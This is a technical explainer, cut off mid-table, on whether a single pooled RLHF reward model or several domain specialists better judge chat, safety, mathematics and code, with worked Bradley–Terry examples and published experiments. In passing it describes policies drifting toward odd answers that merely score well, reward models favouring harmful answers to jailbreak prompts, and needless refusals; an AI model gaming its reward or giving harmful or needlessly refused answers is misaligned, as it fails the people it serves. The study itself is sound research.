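# One reward model or several: how well a reward model fits different domains in reinforcement learning from human feedback

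## What a reward model learns, and what counts as a domain

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to give answers that people prefer. After pretraining alone, a language model only continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with unrelated scraps of web text. RLHF is one of the training stages that turn such a model into an assistant. OpenAI established the approach in 2022 with InstructGPT, and ChatGPT made it famous later that year.

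Reinforcement learning from human feedback needs judgments on far more answers than people could read, so it uses a reward model, a second network trained on recorded human preferences to score any answer. Those preferences usually come from several domains, such as chat, safety, mathematics, code and summarisation, and it is common to train one reward model on all of them together. Whether one model can judge every domain well is an open question, and using either one model or several has practical drawbacks.

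### From one preference to a fine-tuned model

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), uses the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The language model being trained, called the policy, has already learned to answer questions by imitating answers that people wrote. Three steps follow.

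The first step is to collect preferences. The policy writes two answers to the student. One suggests apologising, explaining the delay and promising a date. The other suggests saying you were busy, since professors have to put up with it. A labeller marks the polite answer as better. The prompt, the two answers and the label make up one preference pair. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Each contractor ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

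Next comes the reward model. It is usually a language model itself, with the layer that predicts the next word replaced by one that outputs a single number. Suppose it gives the polite answer 2.0 and the curt one 0.5. The difference, 1.5, is the score gap. To connect scores with preferences, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption from the statistics of paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, given prompt $x$, depend on the score gap alone:

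$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 82%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the preferences people actually recorded become as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

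For the student's pair the loss is 0.20. With the two scores swapped it would be 1.70, and the correction would be correspondingly larger.

In the last step the policy answers prompts again, the student's among them, and no labeller looks at the results. The reward model scores each new answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A KL penalty holds the policy back. It measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a coefficient β sets its strength:

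$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on answers that resemble those in its training data. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards odd answers that happen to score well.

### Scores without an absolute level

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 10 to the scores of both answers to the student leaves the gap at 1.5, the probability at 82% and the loss at 0.20. The added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, say +10 for the student's question and −3 for an algebra problem. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent when their difference depends only on the prompt, $r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$, and prove that equivalent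 functions imply the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy under the objective above. Preference data therefore cannot single out one reward function. Zeng and colleagues point out that getting a unique one requires fixing the score of a reference answer for each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues adopted a simpler convention, shifting all scores by one constant so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

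The fine-tuning algorithms now in common use fit this well, because they compare answers to the same prompt. If the policy writes three replies for the student that score 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, RLOO subtracts the mean of the other two scores from the best reply's score, which gives that reply a credit of 2.25. GRPO, a similar algorithm, subtracts the mean of the whole group from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Adding a constant to all three scores changes neither result.

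A reward model's scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt. If it gives 4 to a proof and 2 to a letter of condolence, that doesn't mean the proof is the better piece of work. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device". A higher average score in one domain than in another is therefore no sign that the model misjudges either. A misfit has to show up within a prompt, as a wrong order or a score gap of the wrong size. The size matters because, under Bradley–Terry, the gap is the log odds that one response is preferred to the other.

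The missing level does matter when someone compares scores across prompts, for instance to keep the best 30% of a large pool of answers as training data. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this on six reward models by subtracting from each score the model's mean score for other answers to the same prompt, which doesn't change the rankings within a prompt. The selected answers got worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. The drop was largest for a model trained only on preference pairs. Its raw scores evidently held some information about which prompts had good answers, even though the loss doesn't require that.

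They also trained matched pairs of reward models, with and without a term tying a prompt's mean score to the mean human rating of its answers. At the larger of two sizes, the version without the term had a higher pairwise accuracy (the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher), at 76.1% against 75.3%, but it selected answers rated 0.12 points lower. Pairwise accuracy does not measure whether a prompt's mean score is right. Training a separate reward model for each domain creates the same problem, because the models' scores have no common zero. This does no harm as long as the same model scores all of a prompt's answers.

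### What makes a domain

A domain here is a set of prompts whose answers are judged by the same standard. The student's question belongs to chat, where a good answer is helpful and tactful. In mathematics, the answer has to be right and the steps valid. Code has to run and do what the user asked for, and a summary has to be faithful to its source and cover the main points. Safety is a difficult case because a polite refusal may be the best reply to a request for help with a crime and useless as a reply to almost anything else. Ouyang and colleagues faced this conflict between helpfulness and safety with InstructGPT. They put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, then asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

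*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) formalizes the same idea by defining each domain as a set of prompts paired with its own reward function. For mathematics and code, that function is often a verifiable reward, computed by a check such as a unit test or a match with a known answer. Where such a check exists, the policy can train on those tasks without a reward model. RLHF has therefore become one of several components of post-training, but judgment is still needed to evaluate a proof without a known final answer, or code that should also be readable.

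In practice, researchers define domains more loosely. The InstructGPT team sorted its prompts by use, with 45.6% asking for a piece of writing, 11.2% for brainstorming, 8.4% for chat and 4.2% for summarisation. One team of contractors judged all of these, so the categories describe tasks more than standards. Other researchers treat each dataset as a domain. *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism* (Namgoong, Jung and colleagues, 2024) does this with five public datasets. One, from Anthropic, mixes comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of harmlessness, so a single domain contains two standards. Another, HellaSwag, is a sentence-completion test in which the "preferred" answer is the correct ending. Differences between such datasets reflect who wrote the answers and how the researchers formatted them, as well as what counts as a good answer.

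Two other kinds of variety are easy to mistake for variety of domain. One is the set of qualities that a single answer has. InstructGPT's labellers gave each answer an overall mark from 1 to 7 and also recorded, among other things, whether it made up facts, kept to the constraints in the instruction or gave harmful advice. These dimensions of quality apply to every answer in every domain, but their weight varies. Tact, for example, matters a great deal in the reply to the professor and hardly at all in a proof. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how quality and domain can get mixed up. A Bradley–Terry reward model combines all the dimensions into one number. If most of the preferred answers in its training data are polite or detailed, it may learn to give higher scores to polite or detailed answers on all prompts, even where those qualities are irrelevant.

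People also disagree about the same prompt. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so a reward model with about 72% accuracy on such data agrees with a labeller about as often as another labeller would. Ouyang and colleagues also split the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group, against 72.4% on the groups whose preferences were in the training data. This is a small loss, at least among contractors hired for the same project.

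Differences between domains and disagreements between people call for different remedies. A single reward model could, in principle, apply one standard to algebra and another to condolence letters, because its input includes the prompt, which usually indicates the domain. Its input does not identify the labeller, so when two labellers disagree about the same letter, the model can only learn a compromise between them. If a model trained on many domains scores some of them badly, the cause must be the data, the model's size or how it was trained, rather than the difference in standards itself.

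### The claim and its three parts

Namgoong and colleagues write that training a single reward model across various domains may produce cases where "the model is not fit for specific domains". They add that data from a new domain forces developers to retrain the reward model from scratch. They make both claims to motivate their own method, which picks a reward model for each prompt, and they hedge the first with "may". Breaking the claim into questions that an experiment could answer helps show how far it holds.

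To test whether pooling lowers accuracy, one can train a pooled reward model on preference pairs from several domains and a specialist on pairs from only one of them, then compare their pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs from the specialist's domain. Interference means that the pooled model does worse because of what it learned from the other domains. *RM-OPD* (2026) makes a similar comparison. It trains separate judges for mathematics, code and safety, treats each judge's accuracy as the ceiling for its domain, and tests whether training on the mixture can reach all three ceilings at once.

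A drop in accuracy may or may not harm the policy, so its effect on the policy has to be tested separately. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that was used to evaluate more than 100 reward models, warns that picking the top scorer does not guarantee a good policy. Results can be much worse, for example, when the reward model and the policy come from different base models. The surest test is to fine-tune a policy and measure what it can do. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports a run in which half the prompts were mathematics and half were chat, and the same reward model scored both. The policy improved at both, with no loss in mathematics, so one general reward model was enough for that pair of domains.

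The remaining question is whether several reward models would do better than one with the same resources. Several models take more memory and require a way to choose which of them scores a given prompt. A fair comparison must account for total size and training data, since five specialists together may have several times the parameters of the pooled model they beat. The complaint about retraining also concerns upkeep rather than fit, and it is a little overstated. The Bradley–Terry loss allows a developer to continue training an existing reward model on pairs from the new domain. The model may then get worse at the old domains, and retraining on everything is the cautious way to avoid that.

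There are three designs for handling several domains. The default is a single pooled reward model. At the other extreme, each domain has its own reward model, and a fixed rule or a learned router assigns prompts to them. Between these is a single reward model that takes the domain into account. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to build one. The first puts a system prompt, an instruction ahead of the conversation, before the text to be scored and words it differently for different domains. The second scores several qualities separately and adds a small gating layer that weights the scores according to the prompt.

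Developers also split the policy by domain. In several recent recipes, they train a specialist policy for each domain, then merge the specialists into one model by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own outputs and learns from the specialists' token probabilities. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten each behind DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. These recipes do not settle whether the reward model also needs to be split.

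## How training on pooled data can misfit a domain

There is a good reason to doubt that pooling does any harm, since the prompt usually reveals the domain. Suppose someone has trained a perfect specialist for each domain. A single function can reproduce them all by looking up the prompt's domain, $d(x)$, and returning the matching specialist's score:

$$r(x,y) = r_{d(x)}(x,y)$$

With enough data and a large enough network, pooled training should find this function. The pooled loss is a weighted average of the losses in each domain, $L(r) = \sum_d \lambda_d L_d(r)$, where $\lambda_d$ is domain $d$'s share of the preference pairs. If no prompt belongs to two domains, changing the scores on algebra problems does not change the loss on condolence letters. The combined function minimises every term, so it minimises the sum, whatever the shares are.

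This argument, the representability objection, implies that a difference in standards cannot by itself make a pooled reward model misfit a domain. Pooling may even help when domains call for overlapping skills. In *Visual-ERM* (2026), a reward model trained on charts, tables and vector graphics together did better overall than models trained on only one of them. But the objection holds only if the standard can be inferred from the prompt, the network can represent the combined function, and training finds that function, and any of these conditions can fail.

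### A cautious answer in two domains

The simplest failure is a reward model that makes no use of the domain. Suppose half the training prompts are red-team prompts, written to provoke harmful answers, and half are ordinary questions. For each prompt, a labeller compares a cautious answer, which hedges or declines, with a direct one. Labellers prefer the cautious answer 90% of the time on red-team prompts and 20% of the time on ordinary ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the correct score gap between the cautious answer and the direct one is the log odds of that preference:

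$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = 2.20 \;\text{ (red-team)}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} = -1.39 \;\text{ (ordinary)}$$

A model that detects only whether an answer is cautious must give the same reward gap between cautious and incautious answers on every prompt. The cautious answer wins 55% of comparisons across its training data, so it learns a gap of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. This gap has the right sign but is far too small for red-team prompts, and it has the wrong sign for ordinary ones. The model's pairwise accuracy is 90% on red-team prompts and 20% on ordinary ones, an average of 55%. A model with the correct gap for each type of prompt would average 85%.

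The mix of data determines which domain the model misfits, even when preferences within each domain stay the same. If red-team prompts make up a share $q$ of the data, the cautious answer wins $0.9q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.7q$ of all comparisons. This is more than half only when $q$ exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. At 40%, the cautious answer wins 48% of comparisons and the gap becomes −0.08. The model then ranks answers to ordinary prompts correctly, but its accuracy on red-team prompts drops from 90% to 10%.

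Telling the model the domain solves the problem, provided the information enters in the right form. Let $C$ be 1 for a cautious answer and 0 for a direct one, and let $D$ be 1 for a red-team prompt and 0 for an ordinary one. The score $r = aC + bD$ is no improvement. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so $bD$ cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What works is an interaction term:

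$$r = aC + b\,CD$$

The gap is now $a$ on ordinary prompts and $a + b$ on red-team prompts, so setting $a = -1.39$ and $b = 3.58$ gives both correct values. A typical reward model ends in a linear layer, which can only add up weighted features, so the layers beneath it have to compute a feature for the combination "cautious answer to a red-team prompt".

### Receiving the prompt and using it

The loss does not force a reward model to use the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, note that possible answers vastly outnumber training examples, so each pair of answers usually appears with only one prompt. A model can then lower its loss by widening the gap within each pair, even if it ignores the prompts. They tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a published reward model, on two of its training datasets after replacing the prompts with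 others from the same data. The score gaps stayed centred on their original values. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports something similar for reasoning problems, where deleting the question generally changed the scores less than deleting parts of the solution.

Pooling is less harmful than these results suggest, because an answer often reveals what its prompt asked. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, predicted preferences from numerical representations of the answers and found that adding the prompt did not improve the predictions. They suspect this is because answers tend to repeat the details that matter, such as the destination and budget of a trip. Similarly, a proof is recognisable as mathematics without the question. The risk is greatest for features that look the same in every domain but are better in some than in others,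 such as a polite refusal, which reads much the same whatever the request was.

As with caution, any single weight on length will be wrong for some prompts. A correct answer to a mathematics question can be short or long. *One Bias After Another* (2026) built a test from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by comparing incorrect answers with concise and verbose correct ones. The verbose answers averaged 477 words. An older reward model based on DeBERTa rewarded verbosity, while some of the newest models overcorrected and penalised it. For other prompts, people prefer the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments with two methods of weakening the link between length and reward. Both lowered overall accuracy, and they more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

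### Standards that the prompt does not show

A reward model that made full use of the prompt would avoid all of these errors, unless the standard depended on something missing from its input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but that the reward model does not receive, such as the labeller's identity or the labelling instructions. For example, half the comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset are for helpfulness and half are for harmlessness, but nothing in the model's input shows which of the two the labeller was judging.

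To measure the effect, they trained reward models that output a mean and a variance for each answer instead of a single score. In these models, the visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined. An aggressive prompt often hints at the objective, so the context is only partly hidden, but much ambiguity evidently remains.

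In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer 13,000 instructions in four roles: researcher, corporate manager, talk-show host and poet. They labeled the researcher's answer as the preferred one in the academic domain, the manager's in business, and so on, with a plain answer losing in all four. If these pairs are pooled without the domain names, a reward model can't tell which domain's standard applies. Each comparison between two roles' answers then appears twice, with opposite labels, so the model can get at most half of these comparisons right. Each domain has three of them for every comparison with a plain answer, so the best possible average accuracy is 62.5%. Separate models for the four domains averaged 83%. The preferences were simulated and chosen to conflict, so they show how bad the problem can get more than how common it is.

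Real preference datasets also conflict. Movva and colleagues compared several of them, after removing most prompts with objectively correct answers, and controlled for response length. In data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Flippant jokes raised the win rate in the Reddit and Arena data but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Part of this conflict comes from differences in the prompts, which a reward model could learn. But many of the refusals that Arena users voted down were correct refusals of toxic requests, so similar requests have opposite labels in different datasets. A reward model trained on the Arena data scored 8.9% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. Reversing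 the labels of the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest raised the score to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere.

### What the compromise looks like

When hidden standards disagree, a reward model has to settle on one ranking, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved which one it is. For a fixed prompt with a set $A$ of possible answers, let $p(a,b)$ be the share of all labels, under every standard together, that prefer $a$ to $b$. The Borda count of an answer is its average share of wins:

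$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)$$

Their theorem states that Bradley–Terry training gives $a$ a higher score than $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a score function that can take any form. The reason is fairly simple. Where the loss is lowest, its derivative with respect to the score of $a$ is zero, which works out as

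$$\sum_{b} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for $a$, and the right side is the number $a$ has in the data. The left side grows with $r(a)$, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

Training on pooled data can produce odd rankings. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the candidate responses are a full answer, a partial answer that only warns of the dangers, and a refusal. Helpfulness labels make up 60% of the data and rank the responses in that order. Harmlessness labels make up the other 40% and rank the partial answer first because it may prevent an accident, the refusal second, and the full answer last.

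| Answer | Wins against full | Wins against partial | Wins against refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Partial | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

(Leaving out each answer's comparison with itself does not affect the order.) The partial answer gets the highest score, although 60% of labels rank the full answer above it. If the refusal had not been a candidate, the full answer would have come first. The full answer also outscores the refusal, although every harmlessness label ranks the refusal higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute some jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into a harmful answer, to the same process. Their reward model trained on both halves of HH-RLHF scored the harmful response higher on 25% of such prompts, compared with under 4% for one trained on harmlessness alone.

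An answer's score depends on which answers it was compared with. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines the Borda score with the alternatives weighted by how often they occur, so in practice the ranking depends partly on which models wrote the answers. Real datasets also fall far short of the theorem's assumptions, because they contain only a few answers per prompt and the network has to generalise to the rest. The theorem describes the result that training tends towards, and a particular reward model may differ from it.

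Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the scores rank answers by their average value across contexts if hidden context acts like random noise, with the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. The ranking can be distorted when hidden context affects some answers much more than others. They give the example of an assistant for college applicants whose mostly well-off users prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US programme for low-income students. Information about the grants would help a few users a lot and barely inconvenience the rest, but each comparison records only which answer the user preferred. No method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, however many there are. Fixing this requires recording the context or asking for more information than a choice between two answers.

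With three or more answers there may be no set of scores that fits the pooled percentages at all. Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, describe pooled data as a mixture of $K$ Bradley–Terry models, which may stand for types of user, task domains or annotation protocols:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_w) - r_k(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $w_k(x)$ is the probability that standard $k$ applies to prompt $x$. If the prompt determines which standard applies, one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, and the formula reduces to the single reward function of the representability objection. Otherwise, the mixture is generally not a Bradley–Terry model. *MiCRo* (2025), which uses the same formula for groups of annotators, warns that a single reward function will systematically underfit in this case.

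*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives the clearest case. Three equally common standards rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB. In the pooled data, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the labels. To match these labels, a reward model would need a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, in each comparison, for a total of 2.08. But the score gaps around a cycle must add up to zero, so the best the model can do is score all three answers equally and predict 50% for every comparison.

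### Limited capacity

The same work separates this problem from a lack of capacity. Dong and colleagues treat a reward model as a network that turns the prompt and answer into a representation $\phi(x,y)$, with a small head on top that computes the score. They measure its loss against $L^*$, the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the pooled percentages for every pair, and show that the excess splits exactly in two:

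$$L(r) - L^* = E_{\text{emb}}(\phi) + E_{\text{agr}}(\phi, r)$$

The embedding loss, $E_{\text{emb}}$, comes from answers that the representation fails to tell apart. The agreement cost, $E_{\text{agr}}$, comes from preferences that no set of scores can fit, such as the cycle. A richer representation reduces the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost, because it reveals disagreements that a coarser one hides. In tests on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. In principle a head could ignore the added detail and do no worse, so this result presumably reflects how the models were fitted, but it does suggest that using a bigger network doesn't resolve conflicting labels.

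A small network may lack the capacity to represent every combination of domain and relevant feature. Language models that judge answers by following written guidance provide some evidence of this. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) generated a single guide for a benchmark with four domains, and the guide typically contained separate branches for different kinds of task. It helped the stronger judges but did not help Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and sometimes made them slightly worse. The paper attributes this to small models struggling to follow so many conditions. This is only indirect evidence about small reward models, because following instructions is a different skill from learning preferences in training.

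### Conflicting gradients and unequal shares

Even if the network can represent the right function, training has to find it. Let $g_d$ be the gradient of domain $d$'s loss with respect to the model's parameters. A training step on domain $d$ moves the parameters by $-\eta g_d$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To first order, the loss in another domain $e$ then changes by

$$\Delta L_e \approx -\eta\,\langle g_e, g_d\rangle$$

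When the inner product of the two gradients is negative, a step that lowers the loss in $d$ raises it in $e$. *RM-OPD* gives the version for a step on a mixture of domains:

$$\Delta L_e \approx -\eta\Big[\lambda_e \lVert g_e\rVert^2 + \sum_{d \neq e}\lambda_d \langle g_e, g_d\rangle\Big]$$

The first term is the improvement on domain $e$ from training on its own data. If conflicts with the other domains outweigh this improvement, the model gets worse at $e$ even while the total loss falls. *RM-OPD* attributes to this a pattern in reward models that write out their judgments, where gains in one of safety, mathematics and code come with losses in another.

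Such a conflict does lasting damage when the model cannot fit both domains, as in the example of the cautious answers. The model that ignores the domain has one parameter, the gap $a$, and each domain's gradient is the predicted share of wins minus the actual share. At the start, $a = 0$ and the prediction is 50%, so the gradients are −0.4 for red-team prompts and +0.3 for ordinary ones. Their product is negative (−0.12), which means they conflict. At $a = 0.20$, the gradients are −0.35 and +0.35. If each domain supplies half the data, they cancel, and training stops with neither domain fitted.

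With the interaction term added, the two domains' gradients with respect to $a$ and $b$ start at (−0.4, −0.4) and (0.3, 0), and their inner product is again −0.12. But training can now continue until both gradients are zero, at $a = -1.39$ and $b = 3.58$, where the model fits both domains perfectly. Negative inner products during training are therefore weak evidence of a misfit. Gradients that are still large and opposed once training has settled are much stronger evidence, because they mean that the model's parameters are a compromise between the domains.

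Conflicts can do more harm in a large network than in this two-parameter example, because the network's loss surface may have more than one minimum and training may end before the conflicts are resolved. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, trained their reward models for only one pass through the data. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* found frequent conflicts between chat and mathematics, which varied considerably across the network, but it measured them while training a policy, so direct measurements on reward models would help.

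The shares $\lambda_d$ matter when a model has to compromise, and they are rarely equal. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset that Wang, Zeng and colleagues published in 2025, general prompts make up 46% of the samples, code 22%, multilingual prompts 20% and science and mathematics 12%. Prompt counts can also misrepresent a domain's share. A generative reward model writes out a judgment, so if training averages the loss over tokens, domains with longer judgments get more weight. With equal numbers of prompts, judgments of 900 tokens in mathematics and 300 in safety would give mathematics three quarters of the total weight. *RM-OPD* corrects for this by reweighting each domain to a chosen share.

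Low accuracy in a domain with a small share of the pooled data may come from having too few examples rather than from interference by other domains. A specialist trained on the same few pairs would also be short of data, and might do worse than a pooled model that has learned something useful from the other domains.

### How agreement sets the size of score gaps

A pooled reward model can rank every pair correctly and still produce scores on very different scales. Under Bradley–Terry, the gap between two answers' scores depends on how consistently labellers choose the better one. If 60% of labels favour it, the gap is ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. If 95% do, the gap is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, about seven times as large. Lambert also gives an older form of the model, in which each item has a positive strength and its chance of winning is proportional to that strength. The better answer is then 1.5 times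 as strong as the other in the first case and 19 times as strong in the second.

Agreement varies by subject. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts. If all pairs within a topic were equally hard, about 85% of labels would favour the better report in law and 79% in the arts. The matching score gaps, which are the log odds of those percentages, would be 1.77 and 1.36. The difference is moderate, but both topics involve expert opinions about long reports. Labels from a unit test never disagree, so the log odds are infinite and no finite gap minimises the loss. The size of the gap then depends on when training stops or how strongly the developer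 penalises large scores.

How people collect labels also matters. Wang and colleagues asked annotators how strongly they preferred one response over another. The ratings clustered around "better" for general, scientific and code prompts, but around no preference for multilingual prompts. The multilingual annotators came from a different company. Wang and colleagues suspect that the other annotators' company may have trained them, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgments, though easier multilingual prompts might also explain the difference. They also discarded pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. This filtering makes the remaining labels more consistent, so applying it to only one domain will widen the score gaps in that domain.

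The score gaps can still accurately predict what people will choose, but they measure agreement, which is a poor guide to how much a choice matters. Nearly everyone may agree that one answer has tidier formatting, while labellers split 60 to 40 over whether another gives dangerous advice. The gap for formatting is then seven times as large, and a fine-tuning algorithm that uses the raw scores will treat tidier formatting as a bigger improvement than safer advice.

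## Experiments that compare mixed with single-domain training

A single reward model can in principle apply every domain's standard, so only experiments can show how far real ones fall short. Anthropic ran the first large set of these experiments in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). They collected the comparisons behind the HH-RLHF dataset and trained reward models of seven sizes on them, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help and picked the more helpful of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the chatbot and picked the more harmful response, which counted as the worse one.

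### Helpful, harmless and mixed data

Bai and colleagues trained reward models on eleven mixtures of comparisons, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, each with 42,000 comparisons. Models trained on only one kind scored far below 50% on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant to harmlessness would have scored about 50% on it, so the helpfulness-only models had learned preferences that often favored the worse response, as would happen if a model preferred direct answers even to red-team prompts. The two standards therefore conflict. This is evidence against using a single-domain model outside its domain, but little evidence against pooling, because models trained on a mixture learned both standards, and for the larger ones the exact proportions made little difference.

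Because the total never changed, a smaller share of helpfulness data also meant fewer helpfulness comparisons, which lowers accuracy with or without interference. This effect is probably small. For models trained on helpfulness data alone, Bai and colleagues fitted accuracy to the number of parameters $P$ and the number of comparisons $D$:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\,\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\,\log\frac{D}{8\cdot 10^{4}}$$

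If the logarithm is natural, halving the data costs about one percentage point.

A second experiment avoided the problem by keeping all the data and multiplying the harmlessness loss by a weight. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4 points in the 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5 points in the 52-billion-parameter model. According to the representability objection, the weight would not affect a model that fitted both domains perfectly. Sensitivity to the weight therefore indicates how much a model has to compromise between the domains, and the largest model had to compromise very little. The average accuracy over the two domains was higher at a weight of 2 or 3 than at 1, which makes sense because the dataset had about twice as many comparisons for helpfulness as for harmlessness.

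To explain why size helps, Bai and colleagues suggest that the models may in effect classify the prompt first and then score the response by the matching standard, and that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones. Another of their tests fits this explanation. They trained a simple detector on language models' internal activations, using only ten harmful prompts, and measured how often it rated a harmful prompt as more suspicious than an ordinary one. It did so 86% of the time with the 13-million-parameter model and 94% with the 52-billion-parameter one. Together these results are good evidence that size reduces interference, although they come from one pair of domains and one family of models, whose smallest member is tiny by current standards.

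Bai and colleagues also added a third domain, summarisation, by rewriting an existing set of summary comparisons as conversations. Large reward models trained on the mixture did as well on summaries as those trained on summaries alone, and as well on helpfulness and harmlessness as those trained without summaries. A request for a summary is easy to recognise, and little that makes a summary good would make a chat response bad. They conclude that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is fairly unusual.

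Mixed training may have a drawback that accuracy doesn't measure. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, meaning that the score gap between two answers accurately predicted how often labellers would prefer the higher-scoring one. Models trained on the mixture were slightly under-confident, with score gaps that were a little too small. A compromise between two standards would have this effect, because it shrinks the gaps even where it doesn't change the order of the answers.

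A later experiment on the same kind of data found a larger loss from pooling. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a specialist on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, and it scored 72.6% on helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for their pooled model. The pooled model had seen all of the specialist's data, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the 4.4-point difference. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) reports that the model was Llama-2-7B fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original weights unchanged. This may have made it harder for the model to learn two standards. The pooled model still did better than either specialist did outside its own domain. The harmlessness specialist scored 49.5% on helpfulness, and the helpfulness specialist preferred the harmful response to 52.4% of jailbreak prompts, about twice the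 pooled model's rate.

### Three specialists against one joint judge

*RM-OPD*, published in October 2026, reports a more detailed comparison that covers three domains and newer models. Its generative reward models write a critique of two answers and then name the better one. The training data are 74,086 preference pairs, split almost equally between mathematics, code and safety. Nearly all the mathematics pairs come from problems whose answers a program can check. The safety pairs include harmless requests that look dangerous, to discourage needless refusals.

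The researchers started from two language models with 7 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. From each, they trained three specialist models, one per domain, and one pooled model on the pairs from all three domains. They trained every model with GRPO, using a reward for naming the answer labelled as better and a penalty for not following the required format. The prompt never mentions the domain, so a pooled model has to infer it from the question and the answers.

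The table gives the share of test items that each model judged correctly, averaged over four benchmarks per domain. It also includes a second pooled model, trained by distillation from the specialists.

| Reward model | Qwen: maths | Qwen: code | Qwen: safety | DeepSeek: maths | DeepSeek: code | DeepSeek: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.5 | 66.2 | 75.9 | 73.7 | 62.9 | 59.9 |
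| Specialist for the domain | 73.7 | 73.3 | 86.1 | 86.9 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
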